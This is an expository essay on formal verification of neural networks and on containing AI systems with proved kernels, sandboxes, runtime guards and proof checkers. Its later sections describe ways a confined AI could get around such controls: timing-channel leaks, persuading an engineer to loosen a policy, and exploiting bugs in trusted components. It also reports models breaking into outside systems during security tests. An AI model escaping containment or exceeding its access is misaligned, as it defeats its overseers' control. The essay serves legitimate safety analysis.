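Urban and Miné report that complete verification methods for networks typically ignore rounding. They conclude from avionics that safety-critical software needs automated tools that remain sound for floating-point arithmetic. Astrée does, and the developers of DeepZ and DeepPoly state that their verifiers do too. A verifier can remain sound by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and by widening the bounds to cover rounding in the network itself, which makes them slightly less precise.

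### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. Elboher and colleagues point out that an incorrect implementation of a sound algorithm can be unsound. Anyone can confirm a reported violation by running the network on the input the verifier found, but a report that no violation exists is harder to check.

Some verifiers therefore produce a proof along with their answer. Marabou, for example, outputs a tree whose branches are the cases it considered. A separate, simpler program can check that each case is impossible, so users have to trust only the checker. But the tree can grow exponentially with the number of units, and producing it prevents the verifier from using some of the shortcuts that make verifiers fast.

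Elboher and colleagues propose proving the property for a smaller network instead. Suppose two units both have outputs between 0.4 and 0.5, and a unit in the next layer gives them weights of 1 and 2. Their combined contribution lies between 1.2 and 1.5, so a smaller network can drop both units and add the interval [1.2, 1.5] in their place. The full proof has two parts:

- The smaller network's possible outputs include every output of the original.
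- None of the smaller network's possible outputs is unwanted.

If the second part fails, the verifier can restore some of the units and try again. The 2025 paper describes the method but leaves its implementation and evaluation for later, so the expected savings have not been confirmed.

### Language models that write abstract operations

New activation functions need new bounds, and someone has to show that those bounds are sound. ProveSound, a tool from *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025), can check this automatically for many operations. It either proves that an operation's bounds hold for every possible description of its input or returns a counterexample.

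Gu and colleagues combined ProveSound with language models. The language model proposes bounds for an activation function, and ProveSound checks them. If the bounds fail, the language model receives the counterexample and a score for how far off its best attempt was, and tries again.

One test case was HardSigmoid, which is 0 up to x = −3, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 3, and stays at 1 after that. Llama 4 Maverick proposed using the straight line between the two ends of the graph as both the upper and the lower bound. For inputs between −4 and 4, that line is at 0.875 when x = 3, below the true value of 1, so the upper bound was unsound. ProveSound rejected it, and Llama found sound bounds after further attempts. GPT-5 needed no counterexamples for this function. The language model doesn't have to be reliable, because its proposals are accepted only with a proof.

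That protection was missing for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use. ProveSound's solver can't handle such functions, so Gu and colleagues checked the bounds by hand. GELU falls to about −0.17 near x = −0.75 and then rises, but they describe it as monotonic, meaning that it never falls as x increases, and take its interval bounds from its values at the two ends of the input range. For inputs between −2 and 0, this rule gives a lower bound of about −0.05, so a verifier that followed it could miss a real error. The correct lower bound is about −0.17 whenever the input range includes the lowest point of the curve.

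## Which learned models have been verified, and for what properties?

The best-known case close to flight software is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small neural networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers describing the encounter, passes them through 300 ReLU units and outputs a score for each of five possible actions. The action with the lowest score becomes the advice. In 2017, Katz and colleagues published ten properties that these networks should have. One is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the one being advised.

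Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 queries. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original attempts took from seconds to days per query, and some never finished. In July 2026, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 and found violations in the other 47. PyRAT, a tool based on abstract interpretation, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45, which is far too little time to go through every on-off pattern of 300 ReLUs.

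Each query concerns a single piece of advice, so a violation doesn't mean that two aircraft would collide. Like Astrée's analysis of flight control programs, these proofs leave out how the aircraft responds.

### The 2026 competition

ACAS Xu is now one of the easier benchmarks in VNN-COMP, a yearly contest between neural network verifiers. The 2025 contest had eight teams and 16 benchmarks in its main track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, 13 tools entered, and the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries about 467 networks. The average time limit per query ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes, depending on the benchmark.

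α,β-CROWN won by settling 3,164 queries, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found violations of 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code.

The 94% figure applies to problems that people chose for a contest, not to learned models in general. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, settled 46% of the queries with a quick search for violations followed by linear bounds, without splitting any problem into cases. However, some benchmarks leave out easy queries on purpose.

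The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on eight of the benchmarks. Parameters are the numbers that training sets.

| Learned model | Parameters | Property | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a model of a quadrotor drone | 275 | The drone keeps moving towards a stable state | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | The system never leaves a safe set of states | 6 | 6 | 0 |
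| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rephrasing a sentence doesn't change its class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice follows a rule in a whole range of situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predictors of aircraft component wear | 60,000–262,000 | The estimate stays within limits or moves the right way | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Slight changes to a picture don't change its class | 123 | 0 | 77 |
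| Traffic sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | Slight changes to a picture don't change its class | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | Slight changes to a picture don't change its class | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG16, the largest network, is checked for one of the narrowest properties. Each query takes one photograph and allows slight changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image. A proof covers only that photograph and those altered versions of it.

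The smallest networks have the strongest verified properties. A safety certificate is a network that marks out a set of states. The verifier checks every state in a bounded region to confirm that the marked states are safe and that no step leads out of the set. A run that starts in the set therefore stays safe however long it lasts. Astrée uses the same kind of closed set to cover a whole flight, but the states in these certificate proofs consist of at most six numbers.

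The quadrotor proofs use a score for each state that must fall at every step. The benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small neural network that approximates them, so the proofs apply to a real quadrotor only if the approximation is good enough.

No tool proved any property of the traffic sign classifiers. Two of the three networks classified more than 95% of German test signs correctly, but in 36 of 45 queries α,β-CROWN found a small change to the image that altered the classification.

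### Wrong verdicts

A correct answer in VNN-COMP earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that causes it. Until 2026 the organisers allowed a small numerical tolerance when checking these inputs, so two opposite answers could in principle both count as correct. They now require the input to meet the specification exactly.

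Eight of the 13 tools received penalties in the main track, 1,135 in all. Of these, 955 went to Agate, an unfinished tool whose author partly blames a last-minute bug that spoiled the violating inputs it found. The published counts combine wrong verdicts with missing or invalid inputs, so they don't show how many penalties were for missed violations. NeuralSAT settled 89% of the sentence queries correctly, but its 86 penalties on that benchmark made its score negative. α,β-CROWN received one penalty, on a benchmark that its own team had designed to catch unsound verifiers by hiding violations where ordinary searches rarely find them.

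A tool that wrongly claims a property holds is penalized only if a rival tool finds a violation. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties held, while the next best tool proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the pictures for which they could find a violation, so a program that always printed "holds" would also have scored 200. ACT may be right, but its score isn't good evidence that the properties hold, and the designers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools.

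The organisers' long-term goal is to require a checkable proof, like the ones Marabou produces, whenever a tool reports that a property holds.

### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves safe against every change up to a given size. Ladner and colleagues give this figure for six networks that had gone through certified training. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each image, with 10,000 images per network.

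| Image set and network | Allowed change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.8% of its range | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 0.8% | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 3.1% | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 3.1% | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, standard | 0.4% | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
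| TinyImageNet, wide | 0.4% | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Networks trained to carry a guarantee against pixel changes of up to 3.1%, which a person would barely notice, are more than 30 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images than networks without certified training. The guarantee still covers only about a third of the images.

Some of the shortfall comes from the verifier, which timed out on one image in seven for the wide network in the second row. That network has the higher ordinary accuracy but the lower certified accuracy. If it is robust on all the images that timed out, its certified accuracy could be almost 75%.

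### Transformers and language models

The vision transformers in the competition are far simpler than the ones people use. Their designers limited them to two or three layers and replaced one of the standard operations, and the networks classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Even so, α,β-CROWN did not settle 77 of the 200 queries within the 100 seconds allowed for each. The queries let each pixel change by at most 0.4% of its range.

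In the sentence benchmark, the verifier examines only small classifiers, not a language model. A larger network turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which a classifier then reads. One classifier has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. For each sentence, the designers generated rephrasings and took the smallest box containing all the resulting numbers. α,β-CROWN found violations in 61% of the boxes, although some of the violating points may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs it did find don't cover the larger network.

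*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers. Zhang and colleagues let every one of those numbers shift by up to 0.002 and checked whether the model's predicted next token could change. For 45 of 50 inputs, each eight tokens long, they certified that the predicted token would still rank above the other 19 most likely candidates. For 20 of the inputs, they certified that it would rank above every other token in the vocabulary of about 50,000.

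These results fall short of proof because they rely on an error estimate from samples, which can miss the worst case. The method approximates most of the network by a linear function, so it needs a bound on the approximation error. A proven bound exists but is very loose, so Zhang and colleagues estimated the error from samples and doubled it to be safe. On a small test model, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of the proven bound. They call their results sound, and a search for counterexamples in 450 cases found none.

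The method also works less well on larger models. For a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, certifying which token the second layer attends to most took about 45 minutes per input. With an allowed shift of only 0.0005, the method succeeded in 41% of cases. A search for violations suggests that the property could hold in as many as 91%.

Zhang and colleagues have firmer results for GPT-2's first layer, where they don't need the sampled estimate. Attention heads move information between positions in a text, and earlier researchers had identified two that seemed to locate an earlier occurrence of a repeated name. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences with shifts of up to 0.0005. They certified that one head kept its target in all 60 sentences, but could certify this for the other head in only one. People who had looked only at the original sentences had given both heads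 the same role.

Understanding a model's mechanism can also make a proof shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024) trained small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list. They worked out how the models did this and used the explanation to prove a lower bound on accuracy without running a model on every possible list. Zhang and colleagues point out that the invariants in those proofs were hand-crafted, so people had to understand the model first.

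All these models are small by current standards. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many as the smallest GPT-2, and some models with published weights now have a trillion.

### From one input to a whole conversation

Even if someone could certify a trillion-parameter model in the same way, the certificate would cover very little text. Zhang and colleagues calculate that shifts of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest replacement token. The certified region around an eight-token input therefore contains no other text, only points between tokens that no user can type. GPT-2 has about 4 × 10^37 possible eight-token inputs, and a long conversation can contain many thousands of tokens.

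The property also requires only that the model's next token stay the same when the numbers change slightly, so the certificate can hold even when that token begins a harmful answer.

Longer replies add another difficulty, because each token the model produces becomes part of its next input. Certifying a 500-token reply takes 500 certificates, each for a longer input than the last. If a certificate fails, the verifier has to follow every token the model might produce at that step. If two tokens were possible at every step, the verifier would have to consider 2^500 replies.

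An agent also reads web pages and program output, and nobody can list all of these inputs in advance. A proof that covers everything the agent might do would need an invariant like those in the safety certificates. Verifiers can check such an invariant when six numbers describe the whole situation, but nobody has written one down for a general-purpose agent.

### What complexity theory predicts

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, a result that *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites as one of the limits on certifying alignment. A VNN-COMP benchmark built from logic puzzles helps to show why. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the puzzle is to find values of true and false that satisfy every clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single unit can represent this clause:

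ReLU(c − a − b)

Each clause has a unit that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. A network can subtract the outputs of all these units from 1, so that its own output reaches 1 exactly when every clause is true. Extra units rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that determines whether the network's output can reach 1 also solves the 3-SAT problem, so verifying networks is at least as hard as 3-SAT.

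If P ≠ NP, no verifier can be fast on every network, but the theorem doesn't show which networks will be slow to verify or how common they are. In 2026, four tools solved all 100 puzzles in the benchmark, which have up to 100 variables each. Difficulty also depends on how a network computes its answer. Another benchmark contains networks rewritten to be harder to verify while still computing the same function. α,β-CROWN settled every query, but PyRAT settled only 78%.

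Until recently, many computer scientists assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP and holds that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. The translation above extended this to ReLU networks. The hypothesis was refuted in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), so lower bounds that depend on it are no longer supported. NP-completeness doesn't depend on it, and P versus NP is still open. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't necessarily make verifiers faster, because translating a network into a formula can make the problem much larger.

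The worst case is harder still for transformers. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified transformer in which each attention step copies information from the single best-matching position. It proves that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with exponential memory. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, even if P equals NP or the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false.

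The difficulty comes from how much a small transformer can express. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that a transformer whose size grows moderately with N can count to 2^(2^N), and that the shortest text it accepts can be roughly that long. For N = 10, that number has 309 digits.

No real language model could read such a text, because each has a limit on the length of its input. The problem is easier for texts up to a fixed length. Anyone can show that an accepted text exists by producing it and running the model on it, so the question is in NP if the length limit counts toward the problem's size. Checking every text one by one would still take far too long, but the EXPSPACE result no longer applies.

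### Learned components in aircraft

DO-178, the standard for ordinary airborne software, calls for engineers to trace code back to requirements, but nobody can trace an individual trained weight to a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed what it calls learning assurance, which adds checks on the training data and the training process. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA left more autonomous systems for later. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint committee, G-34/WG-114, to write an industry standard for aircraft systems that use AI.

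In 2023 EASA published a report with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on using formal methods for learning assurance. Collins also supplied VNN-COMP with the predictors of component wear, three networks that estimate from sensor readings how long a part will last. Seven tools settled all 62 queries about these networks, proving the property in 45 and finding a violation in 17.

Most of the property types that Collins proposed apply only near particular examples from the test data. But some require the estimate to stay within a given range whenever the inputs stay within theirs, much like the input ranges and bounds that Airbus's engineers use with Astrée. Collins wants these networks mainly for planning maintenance, but suggests they could also keep pilots informed about the condition of parts during a flight.

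## Can a small proved component contain a large unproved model?

Verifiers can prove very little about a large language model, but the same was true of most software when engineers first had to run programs they didn't trust. They usually proved something about the program's surroundings instead. An operating system's kernel, for example, controls which parts of memory a program can change and which devices it can use. If the kernel enforces its rules whatever the program does, a proof about the kernel covers programs nobody has analysed.

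### Stopping a run without predicting it

The function Control in the containment theorem has to predict, before a run starts, whether the run will do harm. A guard that watches the run doesn't need to. For example, the program HaltHarm runs a Turing machine T and then calls HarmHumans(). A guard could let through everything the program does except that call, and end the run if the program attempts it. For every T, this guard ends the run just before the harm if T halts, and never interferes if T runs forever.

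The guard doesn't solve the halting problem, because it never gives a verdict on a program that is still running. Someone who has watched HaltHarm run for a year can't tell whether it is about to make the forbidden call. Control has to answer that question in advance, which the guard doesn't need to do.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* identifies which rules a guard can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. According to Basin (2012), all such rules are safety properties, in the sense Schneider had earlier helped to define. A guard can ensure that a program never sends a certain message, but not that it eventually answers a question. The guard must also be able to recognise the bad event as it happens and block it. The rule "never writes outside this block of memory" meets that condition, but "never harms humans" generally doesn't, because an action that looks ordinary today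 may hurt someone next month.

### A kernel proved for any user program

seL4 is a microkernel, a small kernel that provides only basic services such as memory management and message passing. A program running on it can ask the kernel to act on an object only by presenting a capability, a record in protected memory that identifies the object and what the holder may do with it. The processor's memory hardware, which the kernel sets up, blocks direct access to everything else.

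In *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues proved that the seL4 kernel keeps each component within a policy, a graph of which components may write or send messages to which others. Their theorem covers a single call to the kernel. It extends to runs of any length because, if two consecutive calls each change the system within the policy, their combined change is within the policy too. A second theorem shows that a component can't acquire authority beyond what the policy gives it.

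Neither theorem depends on the component's code. Sewell and colleagues assume that components are "permitted to reconfigure themselves arbitrarily", so the bound still holds after a component modifies itself, and no one has to verify the new version. The bound also holds under Assumption 2 of the containment paper, which requires the contained machine to be able to run any program. Linux meets that requirement, and one component in Sewell and colleagues' main example is a complete Linux system with millions of lines of code.

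In that example, a device connects one terminal to either of two networks with different security classifications, and must not let information pass between the networks. The Linux system acts as a router. A small program called the router manager switches networks by deleting the old router, creating a fresh one and connecting it to the other network. No router ever has access to both networks, so Linux doesn't need to be verified. The manager must be verified because it has access to everything, and the integrity theorem doesn't apply to a component with so much authority.

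Keeping the networks apart also requires limits on what components can read. *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* proved such limits, again allowing a partition to contain a whole Linux system.

seL4's developers report that nobody has found a functional defect in its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since they completed the first proof in 2009. They have found defects in unverified parts, including the multicore version and the code that starts the kernel. According to seL4's *Fact Sheet*, the proofs run to 1.3 million lines. At a similar ratio of proof to code, proving all of Linux would be a huge job, so it helps that only the small component underneath needs a proof.

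### Code that can't reach outside its memory

Software fault isolation puts untrusted code in the same memory space as the program that uses it, such as a web browser, without a separate kernel-enforced boundary. It checks beforehand that the code can't read or write outside its own region. *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (Sotoudeh and Yedidia, 2025) notes that this property is undecidable for arbitrary machine code. The system it verifies, Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI), therefore accepts only programs made entirely of approved instructions.

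The sandbox is a block of 4,294,967,296 bytes. One register (a storage slot inside the processor) always holds the block's starting address, and no approved instruction can change it. A second register holds the address for most reads and writes. A program can set this second register only by adding a 32-bit number to the starting address. That number is between 0 and 4,294,967,295, so the resulting address is always inside the block, whatever the program has computed. An access that runs slightly past either end of the block lands in an unused region, which ends the program.

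Ordinary compiled programs rarely pass this check, so LFI comes with a modified compiler that inserts the addition before each doubtful access. The addition doesn't change an address that is already inside the block. If the address is outside, the program reads or writes the wrong place in its own sandbox and may malfunction, but the browser is unaffected. Astrée's users had to remove a false alarm by proving the error couldn't happen, whereas LFI's compiler makes the error harmless.

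Sotoudeh and Yedidia then proved the checker sound. The approved instructions may appear in any order, so they only had to show that each one, when run from a state that satisfies the invariant, makes no successful access outside the sandbox and either preserves the invariant or ends the program. They went through all 2^32 possible instruction codes and tested every one the checker accepts, which took about 20 hours on a 160-core machine for each of LFI's two versions. They found no errors in the checker, although earlier versions of it had approved instructions that changed registers in unexpected ways. The proof does not cover the runtime, which carries out the sandboxed program's requests to draw on the screen or use the network.

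WebAssembly, a format in which websites send fast code to browsers, gives a similar guarantee. *Gobi* (2019) describes it as a practical basis for fault isolation because each module can access memory only within a single region. The guarantee depends on the compiler that translates WebAssembly into machine code, and *Extending Lifetime of Embedded Systems by WebAssembly-based Functional Extensions Including Drivers* (2025) calls verifying such compilers an open question.

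Linux uses static analysis for eBPF, which lets users load small programs into the kernel. Before a program runs, the eBPF verifier must use abstract interpretation to establish that the program finishes and that its memory accesses stay within bounds. *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier* (Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues) describes the verifier as arguably the most widely used abstract interpreter in the world, since it runs on billions of devices.

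The eBPF verifier has made both kinds of error. Linux's developers built it without a soundness proof, and Shachnai and colleagues found 27 previously unknown bugs across 16 versions of the kernel, all since fixed. The verifier also refuses safe programs. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) collects 72 changes that programmers made to satisfy the verifier, and confirms that the original program was safe every time. Most often, the program had exceeded the verifier's limits on size or complexity, and the programmers had to split or simplify it.

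A run-time guard can compensate for an analyser's mistakes. *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* describes a way to rewrite a program so that, as it runs, it checks values against the sets that the eBPF verifier computed for them. If a value falls outside its set, the program ends. Memory safety then no longer depends on the verifier having computed those sets correctly.

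### Acting before the last recoverable state

Ending a program is a safe response in a browser but not in a moving car or an aircraft. Runtime assurance provides an alternative. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, an unverified controller normally operates the machine, a decision module checks its commands, and a simple verified controller takes over when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup controller performs one predefined manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards.

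The hard part is choosing when to switch. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety constraint, and recoverable if the backup controller can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. A car five metres from a wall at motorway speed is in an admissible state, since it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because no controller can prevent the crash.

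Suppose a car's backup controller brakes at b = 8 metres per second squared. From speed v, the car needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, which is 25 metres at 20 metres per second. A state is recoverable if the distance d to the obstacle ahead is at least this stopping distance. Full braking reduces both distances by the same amount, so a recoverable state stays recoverable while the car brakes.

Now suppose the car is 26 metres from the obstacle, the guard checks commands every tenth of a second, and the main controller wants to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. The car is still recoverable, with a metre to spare. But in the next tenth of a second it would cover 2.0 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second. It would then have 24.0 metres left and need 25.8 to stop. At the next check it would be too late, so the guard has to refuse this command now. The condition for allowing a command is

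d − s ≥ v′²/(2b)

where s is the distance the car would cover before the next check and v′ is its speed at that moment. From 28 metres away, the same acceleration would pass.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the general version of this test, which checks what would happen if the complex controller acted for one interval and the safe controller then took over for good. A system that starts in a recoverable state always stays in one, because at each check either the proposed command leads to another recoverable state or the safe controller acts and keeps the system in one. The guard has to predict the car's motion for a tenth of a second but doesn't have to predict the controller's behavior, so the controller could be a neural network of any size. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes this pattern for learned controllers because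 complete verification of realistic ones is still infeasible.

The car's recoverable states have a simple formula, but those of most machines don't. Designers often settle for a smaller set they can describe, so the guard raises false alarms, interrupting the main controller when it doesn't have to.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that even the backup controller does not need to be verified. In such designs, the guard always holds a sequence of commands it has already checked and found safe. It accepts a new command only if it comes with a new sequence that passes the same check. Otherwise, it follows the old sequence. In a case study on groups of F-16 aircraft, the architecture provably prevented collisions even though neural networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

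Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and reward, call a similar guard a shield. It checks each action against formal rules and replaces any that would break them. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a shielded AI loses control over any decision that the language of the rules can't express. This makes the AI less useful, and the loss will be larger for a general assistant than for a car, but the guarantee still holds for the actions the shield allows.

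### Making the author supply the proof

A system that writes programs could also prove them safe. With proof-carrying code, the author sends a proof with the program, and the computer that will run the program only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding it.

In *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, Sun (2025) proposed adding this to Linux for programs that the eBPF verifier can't handle alone. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes u bytes into an 800-byte buffer, where u can be anything from 0 to 800, and then writes at most 800 − u more bytes, starting at position u. The second write can't go past u + (800 − u) = 800, so the program is safe. But the eBPF verifier works with intervals, so it tracks only that the start and the length each lie in [0, 800]. It calculates that the write could reach byte 1,600 and rejects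 the program.

Under Sun's proposal, the kernel sends the exact condition it couldn't establish to an outside solver, which returns a proof that the error is impossible. In this example the proof has 33 steps, and the important one cancels u against −u. With such proofs, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously refused. The largest proofs took up 8.4 megabytes, and the kernel checked them in about three seconds. Nobody has to trust such solvers, which have more than 500,000 lines of code, because a checker of about 5,000 lines verifies their proofs.

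When Cai and colleagues tried to formalise the 5,000-line checker, they found 13 bugs and showed that a forged proof could get an unsafe program accepted. They replaced it with Keel, a checker they proved correct in the proof assistant Lean. The guarantee covers every possible input, including malformed ones from a hostile author. They also proved that Keel's running time grows only in proportion to the input's size, so nobody can tie up the kernel with a specially made proof. On 1,891 test certificates, Keel accepted every valid one that the old checker had accepted, plus 16 more, and it ran 1.3 times as fast inside the kernel.

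A theorem that covers every input to the checker doesn't depend on how clever the input's author is. A superintelligence could write a program that no human understands, with a proof that no human could have found, and Keel would still accept it only if the stated condition held. But a superintelligence would also be very good at finding mistakes in anything the theorem assumes is correct, which for Keel includes the C compiler and the part of the eBPF verifier that generates the condition. The old checker was small too, and a capable attacker would probably have found some of its 13 bugs before the researchers did.

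AI systems have started to produce this kind of work. *Heimdall* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to translate eBPF programs into Rust, a programming language with stricter safety rules, and formally verifies the translation. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the system found and fixed nine bugs in real programs, and the programs' developers have since acknowledged and fixed eight of them. Lean likewise checked the busy beaver proof that Claude had helped to translate, and would have rejected any mistake the model made.

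The Linux verifier had accepted all nine faulty programs. Heimdall also corrected 137 places, across 115 programs, where the code never checked whether a call to the kernel had succeeded. A program can ignore a failed call and give wrong results while keeping all its memory accesses within bounds. A program written to deceive its users could also have a valid proof of memory safety.

Gumbau Mezquita points out that an AI that must prove each action safe has to wait while the checker works, and can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long. Hasan thinks modern cryptographic proof systems can shorten the wait, because they produce short proofs that a checker can verify quickly. The AI must still find a proof, though, so these systems don't help it take the safe actions whose proofs are too long.

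### Ways around a correct proof

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the parts of the system that the kernel's proofs assume are correct. They include a processor that works as described, about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. Devices that write to memory directly, as many network cards do, can bypass the kernel's protection, so someone has to verify their drivers or exclude the devices.

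Programs can also communicate through timing. Components that share a processor often share its cache, a small store of recently used data. One component can slow another down by filling the cache, and a pattern of slow and fast periods can carry a message. *Time Protection* (2018) notes that the confidentiality proof doesn't cover these channels, and the research group Trustworthy Systems is still working on a formal treatment. Timing channels don't affect the integrity proof. A model confined by seL4 might therefore leak a secret to a cooperating program through timing, but it couldn't use timing to overwrite another component's memory.

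**Configuration.** The integrity theorem takes the policy as given, so if the policy connects a model to the internet by mistake, a correct kernel will let the model use the connection. On some versions of seL4, a tool provably sets up the system to match a written description, but a person can still write the wrong description. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes how models broke into real outside systems during security tests after a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

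A kernel can restrict a model to sending text to one person, but that person may then do what the model can't. If reading the text persuades an engineer to copy a file or loosen the kernel's policy, no component has broken a rule. Designers can prove a limit on how much a model communicates. For instance, twenty yes-or-no answers allow only about a million different sequences. But designers can't work out from that limit how much harm the answers could do, since a single false "yes" to "Is this drug safe?" might cause a great deal.

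**The physical world.** The proof of the car's guard assumes that the brakes can slow the car at 8 metres per second squared. On ice they might manage only 2, and the car would need 100 metres to stop instead of 25. The guard would then intervene far too late, though the proof would still be correct, because it covers only a dry road. Engineers could assume ice everywhere, but the car would then have to drive very slowly even on dry roads. One pessimistic number may be an acceptable substitute for a model of the road, but a guard for a general AI would need a model of everything the AI could affect.

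Some designers have guards judge the meaning of an action instead of a measurable quantity. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes such a gate for AI agents that change cloud computing systems. The gate can ensure that no change takes effect without going through the approval procedure. According to the paper, however, the procedure has only some probability of recognising a harmful change.

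## What would a checker have to prove about a general AI?

A gate can block an AI's harmful actions only if someone has defined which actions are harmful. In HaltHarm, a checker can look for the call to HarmHumans(), but real programs contain no such line. An AI that hurts someone will do it by sending an email, changing a database or answering a question, operations that are nearly always harmless.

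Astrée's designers took most of their specification from the C standard and the processor's documentation. No comparable document exists for harm to humans. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier version of their paper on machines that halt, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge function. Someone would have to decide what counts as harm, describe how the AI's outputs affect people, and set limits on what the AI might encounter.

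### The Boeing 737 MAX

Wrong assumptions about the world can make correct software deadly, as two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner showed. Boeing had added a function called MCAS to the flight control software to improve the aircraft's handling when its nose was high. If a sensor reported that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

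On 29 October 2018, the sensor that MCAS was using on a Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A false reading also set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, and 157 people died.

In its 2019 final report on the first crash, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee blamed the design of MCAS, the assumptions behind it, faulty maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency, but not a coding mistake. MCAS's reliance on one sensor had met the certification requirements because Boeing had assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted movement of the tail.

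A US House committee reported in 2020 that official guidance allowed four seconds for this response. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. MCAS moved the tail by 0.27 degrees per second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time. A pilot who responded in four seconds would have stopped it at about 1.1 degrees, while one who took ten would have responded after the full movement.

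An analyser that checks for run-time errors would not have counted any of this as an error. A better specification might require that no single faulty sensor can put the aircraft in a state from which the pilots can't recover. Astrée already lets a sensor take any value in its range, so a similar analysis with a model of the aircraft added could have shown MCAS repeatedly pushing the nose down. But the verdict would have depended on the response time assumed for the pilots, and the checker might have passed the design if that time was four seconds.

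The investigators did find one fault that a check against written requirements could have caught. Boeing intended every 737 MAX to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the software enabled the warning only on aircraft with an optional display.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the most developed plan for supplying what is missing. Stuart Russell is among the 17 authors. A "guaranteed safe" AI comes with three things:

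- A world model takes the state of the world and an action by the AI, and returns a set of probability distributions over what might happen next.
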